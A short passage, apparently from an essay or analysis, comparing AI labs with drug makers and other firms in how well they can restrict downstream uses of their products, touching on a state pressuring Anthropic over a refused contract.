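AI labs meet the first condition better than robot makers or facial recognition companies do, since very few companies can build a leading model. Cloud access also gives them good control over resale. They are weaker on visibility and money. No state threatened to cut Pfizer off from its other customers when it refused to supply a prison, whereas Anthropic faced possible losses many times larger than the contract.
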